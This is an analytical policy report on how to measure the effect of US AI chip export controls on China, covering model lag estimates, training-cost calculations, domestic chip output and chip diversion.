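# Measuring whether AI chip export controls work: delay, cost, domestic production and diversion

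## What the controls are for and the four measures of their effect

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and the special memory used in them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on export licences and punishes violations. The restrictions in their present form date from October 2022. American officials have since defended them on several grounds, some of which conflict. Some analysts have called them a success and others a failure, sometimes on the same facts, and much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things.

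### Compute, chips and what the rules cover

Training an AI model means adjusting its billions of numbers again and again until its output improves, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. The computing power that does this work is called compute. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in a training run and the ability of the resulting model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000. It cites estimates that by 2030 a single frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached, could need millions. *From Chips to LLMs*, by Kumar and Sahu, reports that one xAI site already housed about 555,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by mid-2026.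 Compute matters after training as well, because a model uses a little more of it for every answer it gives to a user.

Compute is also the ingredient that a government can most easily withhold, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones, while anyone can copy data, software and research papers. David Feith, in *AI American Dream*, expects compute to decide the competition with China, ahead of talent, capital, energy and data. However, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls on their own will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, found that Chinese laboratories had built highly competitive models despite the chip shortage, though they may find it harder to run those models for large numbers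 of users.

An AI chip is a processor that carries out thousands of simple operations at once, while an ordinary processor handles only a few. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by a score for total processing performance. In 2023 it lowered the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 and added a test of performance per unit of chip area, because buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

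A processor's arithmetic speed is wasted if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking layers of memory and placing the stack very close to the processor. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives 3.35 terabytes per second for modern HBM, compared with 25 gigabytes per second for traditional memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supplied essentially all HBM in 2023.

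The controls on chipmaking tools centre on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which cost more than $100 million each. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked a sale to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, that would have brought the first such machine to China in 2019. SMIC has since made fairly advanced chips with older machines by splitting each pattern into several exposures. The three sets of controls support one another because a country that cannot buy the chips will try to make them, which requires both the tools and the memory.

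The US has both tightened and loosened the rules. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for the best AI chips and the tools to make them. Nvidia designed modified versions for Chinese buyers, and in October 2023 BIS controlled those too. It added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. The new administration also required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, but by August it had approved the chip's sale in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In January 2026 BIS opened the stronger H200 to case-by-case licensing, and on 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to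 remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network.

### Activity and outcomes

Official actions are the easiest part of export controls to count. In December 2024, BIS added 140 companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and it added another 65 in two rounds in 2025. Kumar and Sahu put BIS's penalties for chip smuggling to China at nearly $420 million over twelve months. These figures measure the agency's activity but reveal little about the controls' effect on China. Fines can rise because investigators catch a larger share of smugglers or because smuggling has increased. Listing a company may also stop less trade than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021.

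An outcome measure describes a change in what Chinese developers and chipmakers can do. Attributing that change to the controls also requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without them. AI Frontiers offers one for chipmaking. In its account, if the 2019 sale had gone through, SMIC would probably have bought many more of ASML's best machines, the Chinese government would have invested heavily, and SMIC would likely have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. By that comparison, the controls may have severely held back the Chinese industry even if it grows every year. But nobody can observe the counterfactual, and a reader who thinks SMIC would have struggled with the machines will attribute a smaller effect to the controls.

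Harithas warns of "legibility theater", in which analysts measure "what is easily quantifiable, not what matters". The warning also applies to outcome measures, including his own. He argues that compute should be the main unit of comparison and projects 14.3 million AI chips in the United States against 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. But he says this total misses the decisive factor, which is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips, because they are hard to quantify.

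### The four measures

This report combines four measures that recur in the policy literature, usually separately. A commentary in AI Frontiers has the closest set: China's chipmaking, the quality of its models, and its share of the world market for AI infrastructure. This report keeps the first two, adds cost and smuggling, and leaves world market share aside for now.

Delay is the extra time that a Chinese developer needs to train a model of a given level because of the controls:

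*delay = training date with the controls − training date without them*

Delay is measured in months. If a Chinese company trains a model of some level in September and would otherwise have done it in January, the delay is eight months. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* takes this measure from the Cold War, when the Western allies' joint controls slowed their adversaries' technology without preventing them from getting it. Only the lag is observable, meaning the time between a capability's first appearance in an American model and in a Chinese one, and it can differ a good deal from the delay. Part of a lag may come from talent, money or management, and a developer can shorten its lag by learning from a rival's published work, even while a shortage of chips slows its work.

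The cost multiple compares two bills for the same model:

*cost multiple = cost of building the model under the controls ÷ cost of building it with a free choice of chips*

The multiple has no unit, and a value of 1 means that the controls add no cost. Throughout, the denominator is the cost of building models without restrictions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of today's controls with those of the Cold War, quotes the Biden administration's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, on export controls as an asset to "impose costs on adversaries", and the multiple measures those costs. An earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, used the same measure. It projected a roughly tenfold cost penalty by 2027 for developers limited to older, export-compliant chips. The penalty grows over time because everyone else's chips keep improving.

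CNAS estimated in the same report that the cost of training a model to any fixed level falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. At a steady rate, that is a tenfold fall about every 20 months, so a developer whose costs the controls raise tenfold could avoid spending more by waiting roughly that long. This estimate of the delay is probably too short, because part of the fall comes from better chips, which the controls withhold. A developer with enough money could instead pay ten times as much and lose little time, so a high cost multiple can come with a short delay.

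Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. If a company cannot get enough chips at any price, the controls affect it through delay, which a cost multiple does not measure.

Domestic output is the number of AI chips made in China in a year, adjusted for performance:

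*domestic output = the sum, over all types of chip, of (chips made in the year × performance relative to a reference chip)*

Domestic production is measured in chip equivalents per year, such as equivalents of Nvidia's H100. If Chinese factories made 600,000 chips in a year, each a third as powerful as an H100, their output would be 200,000 H100 equivalents. A plain count would treat Nvidia's H20 and H200 as equal, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful. The measure also depends on what counts as "made in China". Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through a shell company until 2024, according to AI Frontiers. Huawei processors that contain chips made in Taiwan are evidence of diversion, and counting them as domestic output would overstate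 what Chinese factories can do.

Domestic producers' share of China's AI chip market is not a reliable measure of their output, because it also rises when imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. It is tempting to use because forecasters publish it. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites the research firm TrendForce, which expects domestic products to take 50 per cent of the market in 2026.

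The diversion rate is the share of controlled chips that reach a prohibited user or place:

*diversion rate = controlled chips diverted ÷ controlled chips in a stated group*

Diversion is measured as a percentage, which can be interpreted only if we know which group of chips it refers to. Suppose smugglers bring 100,000 chips into China in a year. That is 2 per cent of the chips produced worldwide if the total is 5 million, but 20 per cent of the chips sold in the countries the smugglers work through if those sales total 500,000. Both figures are correct, though an exporter will prefer the first and a prosecutor the second. The number of chips counted as diverted also depends on the law. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre moves no hardware, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reported that the November rule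 was in force, under which supplying chips for such rentals above a certain scale requires a licence.

Delay and the cost multiple are defined by comparison with what would have happened without the controls, so they are better measures of effect but harder to estimate. Domestic output and the diversion rate can in principle be measured by counting. Working out the controls' effect from those counts also requires an estimate of what Chinese factories would have made without the controls, or of how much compute the diverted chips added.

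### How the goal decides which measure counts

People have disagreed about what the controls are for since before the first rule. In September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan named computing as one of three families of technology that would be particularly important over the coming decade, and called for the United States to secure "as large a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, as quoted by CSIS). In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should instead stay one step ahead of what China can build, and sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*).

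The two aims call for different rules. A fixed performance threshold gives a growing lead, because American chips improve while the best chip that China may buy stays the same. A sliding scale, one of the options in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, raises the threshold as technology advances and can hold the lead roughly constant. If China were still buying American chips two generations old in 2030, the controls would have met Lutnick's aim but might have failed to meet Sullivan's.

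In a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran name four possible objectives for the controls and ask how to measure success. Each objective has a measure that fits it most closely.

| Goal | Nearest measure | What would count as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow China's technological progress | Delay for AI models, domestic output for chipmaking | A long delay; output well below the counterfactual |
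| Prevent military integration | Diversion rate, with military users counted separately | Almost no chips in military hands |
| Preserve US lead time | Delay, supported by the cost multiple | A delay that lasts as models advance |
| Induce long-term dependence | Domestic output, read together with imports | Low output while Chinese firms keep buying American chips |

Some of these matches are inexact. Lead time depends on both how fast American developers progress and how much the controls slow Chinese developers, so the lead can shrink even as the controls delay Chinese developers more.

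The four measures fit the military goal worst. A low diversion rate can still mean thousands of chips, and a military programme may not need more than that. Chips can also reach the army without being smuggled. When the H20 went back on sale, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked the Commerce Department how it would keep units tied to the People's Liberation Army from benefiting from chips sold to licensed Chinese buyers. Tang and Tran think it is very difficult to check who uses chips inside China, since owners can redirect them after import and shell companies can hide the user. A diversion rate that counts only chips smuggled into China would miss military use of legally imported ones.

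Selling a strong American chip to China shortens the delay, which is a loss if the goal is to slow China but a gain if the goal is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. One contributor to a CSIS debate called controls a "self-inflicted wound" because they push China towards independence. Girishankar and Borman, in *Back & Forth 5*, defend them, arguing that Beijing channels commercial breakthroughs into military capability.

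Selling chips to China to keep it dependent on foreign suppliers works only if Beijing allows that dependence, which seems doubtful. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese regulators approve foreign chips selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also takes a minimum quantity of domestic ones. They think H200 imports are more likely to relieve a temporary shortage while Chinese factories expand than to create a lasting habit. If they are right, the sales shorten the delay caused by the controls and do little to hold down Chinese chip production.

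Which measure matters most also depends on when very powerful AI arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* sets out two scenarios. If it arrives within a few years, a chip shortage in China during that time could give the United States a strategic advantage, so delay matters most. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, so domestic production matters most. People who disagree about the controls often also disagree about when very powerful AI will arrive.

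Several other aims fall outside the four measures. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, officials have also used the controls for revenue, industrial policy and leverage in trade negotiations, and the government now takes a share of the proceeds from some chip sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, according to Lowe (2025), *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. The controls seem to have done well by that standard outside China. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal for Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it.

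The four measures also omit the costs to American companies, which CSIS's *Collateral Damage* argues any evaluation has to include. They omit the capacity to serve users as well. Early in 2025 DeepSeek restricted access to its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. It may have lost a good deal of business because of the controls, but this wouldn't count as delay because R1 was already trained.

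## Model comparisons as evidence of delay

Most public claims about how far the controls have set China back are based on the lag between American and Chinese models. Published estimates of this lag for 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to a year. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from the choice of tests and dates.

### How to compute a lag

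The calculation starts from a score on some scale of ability:

*lag at a score = date of the first Chinese model to reach it − date of the first American model to reach it*

The analyst repeats this for many scores and takes the average. A single test is useful only for a short time, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025.

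Here is the calculation for four scores, using the release dates in Epoch's data.

| Score | First American model | First Chinese model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 136 | OpenAI's o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 139 | OpenAI's o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 1.1 months |
| 142 | OpenAI's o1, 17 December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 7.2 months |
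| 145 | OpenAI's o3, 16 April 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 3.3 months |

The lags average 4.0 months but vary a lot because ability rises in jumps. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3, so it passed the 139 mark a month after o1 but fell just short of the marks above it. Depending on the score chosen, the lag can be almost anything between one month and seven.

The choice of date for each model matters nearly as much. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, and Epoch's data contain both dates. Counting from the announcement raises the lag at 145 from 3.3 months to 7.1, and the average of the four lags from 4.0 to 4.9. Two of the lags in the table are below the four-month minimum that Epoch reports, so Epoch evidently dates or pairs some models differently.

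The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the Qwen model runs from 141.9 to 148.4. It estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the range covers almost six months of progress.

The average is also slow to reflect a growing lag, because it includes only scores that Chinese developers have already reached. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At the end of that year the best Chinese scores were still around 145, so the lag at 150 was almost five months and growing, but the average could not yet include it.

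### The main estimates

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in NIST's newest notices), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

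CAISI borrows its method from the theory of school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability θ and each task as a question with an unknown difficulty δ, and assumes that

*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, using the results of 35 models on 16 tests. It gives equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

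DeepSeek's own results imply that the same model lags by about two months, rather than the eight that CAISI estimated. On the tests that the company chose to report, V4 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Two of CAISI's tests were not public, so developers could not have trained on the answers. On one of them, PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. On a public test of graduate-level science, the two models were one point apart. CAISI has an institutional interest in American leadership. When NIST announced CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it proved that "American AI dominates". Even so, CAISI's estimate is more believable than DeepSeek's, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, while DeepSeek chose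 which tests to report.

The next evaluation showed a shorter lag. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber tasks it was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of about four months. Later CAISI assessments covered only cyber ability. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, above GLM-5.2 in preliminary cyber tests, and CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September. The GLM-5.2 assessment, from July, is therefore CAISI's latest estimate across all fields, and several American models have been released since.

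By late November the press was describing a growing gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from the export controls, China's still-maturing chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. That figure is an upper limit, while Epoch's seven months is an average of past gaps, so both could be right even if the gap had not changed. The think tank CNAS puts China 3 to 12 months behind, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of its report.

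Other widely quoted figures are differences in test scores, which do not translate directly into months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford's annual AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. Bloomberg's analysts credited GLM-5.2, the same model that CAISI placed six months behind, with much of the June improvement.

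Converting a gap in index points into months requires a rate of progress, and that rate keeps changing. At the end of 2025, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 9 points on Epoch's index, which comes to seven or eight months at 14 points a year. But Epoch AI also found that, since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed ones by 8 points and only four months. That implies progress of about 24 points a year. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison overlaps with the national one but is not the same. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported the same four-month lag from Mozilla. Epoch AI dates an earlier 90 per cent acceleration in progress to April 2024. If progress becomes twice as fast, a constant lag of seven months means twice as large a gap in ability.

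### Three clocks

Analysts can measure the lag up to the date when Chinese developers first matched an American model's capability, first used as much training compute, or released a comparable product, and these dates can be years apart.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3 on Epoch's capability index, a level that o3 had passed five months earlier. Epoch estimates that Alibaba trained it with 1.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it marks the figure as speculative. That is less than the roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4, which came out thirty months before Qwen3-Max, in March 2023. Qwen3-Max's apparent lag is therefore much longer when measured by training compute than by capability.

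Capability and compute diverge because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. The American company xAI trained Grok 3 with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in early 2025, and the model scored 138.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came out five months later and scored 145.3 with about a seventieth of the compute. Measuring delay by training compute is more closely tied to the supply of chips, which the controls act on, than measuring it by capability. It still doesn't isolate the controls' effect, since a developer that has found a more efficient method may not want a larger training run.

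Release dates add a different error. The delay that matters here concerns when a developer trains a model, and companies can hold a finished model back for months. The correction is simple to state:

*training lag = release lag + time the American developer held its model back − time the Chinese developer held its model back*

If an American company waits six months to release a trained model and a Chinese company waits one month, a seven-month gap between the releases means the Chinese company finished training twelve months later. Outsiders rarely know either waiting time, so they usually cannot correct for the difference.

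Leading laboratories sometimes withhold models from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks end to end on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it also had strong cyberattack abilities, and put the lag from announcement to release at about four months. The paper was written by employees of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. An analyst who counted only models on general release would leave out Mythos Preview and could find a shorter lag. Anthropic presumably had the model for some time before announcing it, so the lag in training was probably longer than four months, unless Z.ai also waited before releasing its model.

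### Why a lag is not a delay

If the controls do not change when American developers reach a given level, the delay is the difference between two lags:

*delay = lag with the controls − lag without them*

Only the lag with the controls in place can be observed, so estimating the delay they caused requires an assumption about what the lag would have been without them. Epoch puts the observed lag at seven months. If Chinese developers would have trailed by five months without the controls, the controls delayed them by two months. If they would have drawn level, the delay is seven months, and if they would have led by two months, it is nine. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the controls of October 2022, so it has no earlier period for comparison.

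Several things shorten the lag without giving a Chinese company more chips. The most disputed is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes far less compute than discovering the same behaviour by trial and error, but it works only after the stronger model exists. A company that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leading models but would find it hard to overtake them.

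The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November, in a joint report, that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models". The report also recommends penalties for such extraction, which gave the committee a reason to emphasize it, and "much" is hard to convert into months of lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for that model's weakness in cyber tasks. American models often refuse to help with attacks, so a model trained on their outputs could learn little about carrying them out. If that were the general pattern, Chinese models should lag most in cyber, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody has shown by how much.

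Chinese developers also benefit from the research and model weights that American companies release. They learn from published research which methods work, so they use less compute on failed experiments. Open weights can save even more compute. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, and it scored 139.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. Any company could then start from roughly R1's level without training its own model.

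Causes other than export controls can also lengthen the lag, and some would remain if the controls were lifted. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. A company with that revenue would have struggled to pay for the largest training runs even if it could buy any chips it wanted, although Z.ai's stock market value had risen to about $65 billion by July 2026 and it was planning to raise more money. Experienced researchers are also scarce, and a laboratory can lose months to a poor technical decision.

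It is harder to tell whether product choices are an effect of the controls. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts describe American laboratories as spending heavily on compute to maximize performance, while Chinese firms aim for efficiency and may accept somewhat weaker models. The Chinese approach is partly a commercial strategy, since cheap models attract customers, but it may also be partly a response to the chip shortage, which would make it part of the controls' effect. Comparing the models' scores does not separate these two causes.

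Saturated tests, on which the best models get nearly everything right, hide part of the lag because they no longer distinguish between those models. On a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent and Mythos Preview 95.0, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench they scored 41.7 and 80.1. Someone who compared them on school mathematics would conclude that China had caught up. CAISI's average includes three such mathematics tests, so CAISI has to rely on tests in other fields to separate the strongest models.

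### What Chinese developers say about chips

Testimony from developers is one of the few kinds of evidence about the cause of the lag. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about the chip bans in 2024. He had some reason to exaggerate, since a chip shortage excuses any weakness in the product. He also had a reason to keep quiet, because customers and investors may avoid a company that cannot get the chips it needs. DeepSeek later limited access to R1, which is consistent with what he said.

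His statement is good evidence that the controls constrained at least one leading laboratory. It does not say how many months they cost. Within about a year of making it, DeepSeek had released R1, which reached o1-mini's level in a little over four months. The shortage was probably real, and DeepSeek worked around a good part of it, at least in training. It would be wrong to treat R1's success as proof that Liang was mistaken about the chips, because the relevant comparison is with what DeepSeek would have trained if it had been able to buy as many as it wanted. (What R1's predecessor cost to train is a separate dispute, which belongs with the evidence on prices.)

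### Two common inferences

The lag between Chinese and American models might have been shorter without the controls, so a short lag does not prove that they have failed, though critics often argue that it does. Chinese laboratories have reached high scores with a small fraction of the compute that some American models used. With more chips, they would probably have done better and might have taken the lead in some areas. Distillation and published methods could also be keeping the lag short by offsetting a real shortage of chips.

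The critics' argument is stronger when the controls are meant to delay access to a dangerous ability. Defenders who received Mythos Preview in April had about four months to repair their software before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. For them, the length of the lag is what matters, and it was short. Anyone who needed a year to make repairs did not have enough time, even if the lag would have been shorter without the controls.

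A lag does not by itself prove that the controls are working, although supporters sometimes treat it as proof. Developers outside China lag too. The controls do not stop the French company Mistral from buying Nvidia's best chips, but its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, a level that o1-mini had passed almost eight months earlier. It also scored below DeepSeek-R1, which was already more than three months old. The comparison is rough because Mistral is one company, it had less money than the American leaders, and Epoch's range for the model's score is wide. Still, Mistral's case shows that a lag need not come from the controls.

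Changes in the lag could be more informative than its size if only one cause changes at a time. The autumn of 2026 is a poor test because Ahmed's three pressures arrived together, and American laboratories were restricting distillation while Chinese ones were moving to domestic chips. If the lag reaches nine months, some of the increase may come from Chinese laboratories no longer being able to copy American models' answers, so crediting all of it to the chip controls could overstate their effect. But a laboratory short of compute has more need to copy and will fall behind faster when it no longer can, so crediting the increase only to the limits on distillation could understate the effect of the controls.

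## Prices and cost models as evidence of the added cost

Outsiders can estimate the cost multiple without company accounts because chip prices and speeds are fairly well known. For a frontier-sized training run in 2026, the multiple ranges from about 1.4 to 10, depending mostly on which chips a Chinese developer uses and, for smuggled chips, the month of purchase.

### The cost of a training run

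The estimate takes three steps:

*chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × 3,600 × utilisation)*

*cost of the run = chip-hours × price of a chip-hour, including energy*

*cost of building the model = cost of the run + failed runs + experiments + staff*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Companies seldom publish it, so the calculations here assume 40 per cent, with a plausible range of 30 to 50 per cent.

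Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer free to buy any chip would probably have used Nvidia's B300 to train a model of that size in 2026. Nvidia rates the B300 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% of that speed, the run would take 154 million chip-hours, or about 64 days on 100,000 chips.

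The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that a server with eight B300s costs $530,000. Over four years of continuous use, that is $1.89 per chip-hour. IFP also uses Epoch's data on 41 training clusters, in which servers account for 71 per cent of the cost, networking for 19 and energy for 10. Adding networking and energy in those proportions brings the cost of a chip-hour to $2.66 and the cost of the run to about $410 million, or $330 million to $550 million across the range of utilisation. Buildings and interest would add more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* also puts the most expensive run known by July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

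Final training runs account for a small share of spending on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. At the same ratio, a final run that cost $410 million would imply about $4 billion of total spending on research compute.

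When chips become more expensive, a developer's total costs rise by a smaller multiple than its compute costs, because staff costs don't rise with the price of chips. In Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute accounts for 57 to 70 per cent of the total. If compute became four times as expensive and nothing else changed, their total costs would roughly triple.

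### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for the cost of a Chinese model covers only the final training run. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU hour. The figure leaves out experiments, failed runs, staff and the purchase of the chips. CSIS quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who calls counting only the final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost".

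SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, used anonymous sources to estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800. If the count is right, V3's final run used about 0.6 per cent of the hours those chips could supply in a year. The same machines were available for other models and other work, so $1.63 billion isn't the cost of V3. If final runs took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at OpenAI, the compute behind V3 cost about $56 million. That is only a guess, since DeepSeek may run far fewer experiments.

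V3 is also weak evidence of what the controls cost. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that the H800, which Nvidia could at first sell to China, matched the performance of the restricted H100. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so its cost multiple was probably close to 1. On the H20, which RAND rates at 6.7 times worse than the H100, the same run would have taken almost 19 million chip-hours.

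The gap between the $5.6 million and the far larger sums that American companies spend reflects both better training methods and a narrower count of costs. A cost multiple, by contrast, compares costs when only the chips differ. Some commentators concluded from the gap that the controls had failed or even backfired, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the chips.

### A half-speed chip at half the price

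IFP's main cost estimate concerns the B30A, a chip that Nvidia designed for China with half the B300's processors and memory. IFP asked what a cluster of B30As would cost if it matched a B300 cluster in peak speed and memory bandwidth. Such a cluster needs twice as many chips. IFP expected a B30A server to cost 55 per cent as much as a B300 server, so two of them would cost 1.1 times as much. Networking costs double with the number of chips, while energy falls slightly, to 0.8 times. Weighted by the cost shares above, this gives

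*0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24*

IFP rounds this to "about 20%". Most of the extra cost comes from networking. Limiting each chip's performance adds little to a developer's costs if the price falls with performance, because the developer can buy more chips.

The estimate depends on a reported price of $22,500 for a B30A, against $53,000 for a B300. If Nvidia had charged $30,000, the same calculation would give about 1.5. Nvidia might well have done so, given what Chinese buyers have since paid for smuggled chips. The question has stayed hypothetical because Washington has not opened sales of this generation to China. (IFP's larger objection to the B30A was its effect on the compute gap.)

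### One run on four supplies

IFP's method also works for chips that Chinese developers can get. The first input is the number of these chips needed to match one B300. The US government's performance score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, and the B300's score is based on its very high speed on 4-bit numbers. Developers have mostly trained in 8 or 16 bits, so the score probably overstates the B300's advantage. The ranges here run from a 16-bit comparison at the low end to the official score at the high end.

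Matching one B300 takes 15 H20s on the 16-bit comparison and 24 on the official score. IFP reports a price of about $150,000 for an eight-chip H20 server, which draws 4.2 kilowatts, compared with about 14 for a B300 server. On the 16-bit comparison, servers cost 4.3 times as much as for the B300 cluster, networking 15 times and energy 4.6 times, for a weighted total of 6.4 times the B300 cluster's cost. On the official score, the total rises to 9.9 times. Networking makes up almost half of both totals, but a developer could save on it by using slower links for such slow chips. If the network cost no more than the B300 cluster's, the lower total would fall from 6.4 to 3.7 times.

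Between 2.3 and 3.5 of the stronger H200s match one B300, and IFP gives $400,000 to $500,000 for a server.

Huawei's 910C was the best Chinese chip when IFP wrote. IFP's comparisons with the B30A imply a price of about $30,000 per 910C, and it takes 2.6 to 4.4 of these chips to match one B300. IFP also describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, so the high end here assumes that training achieves only 25 per cent of peak speed.

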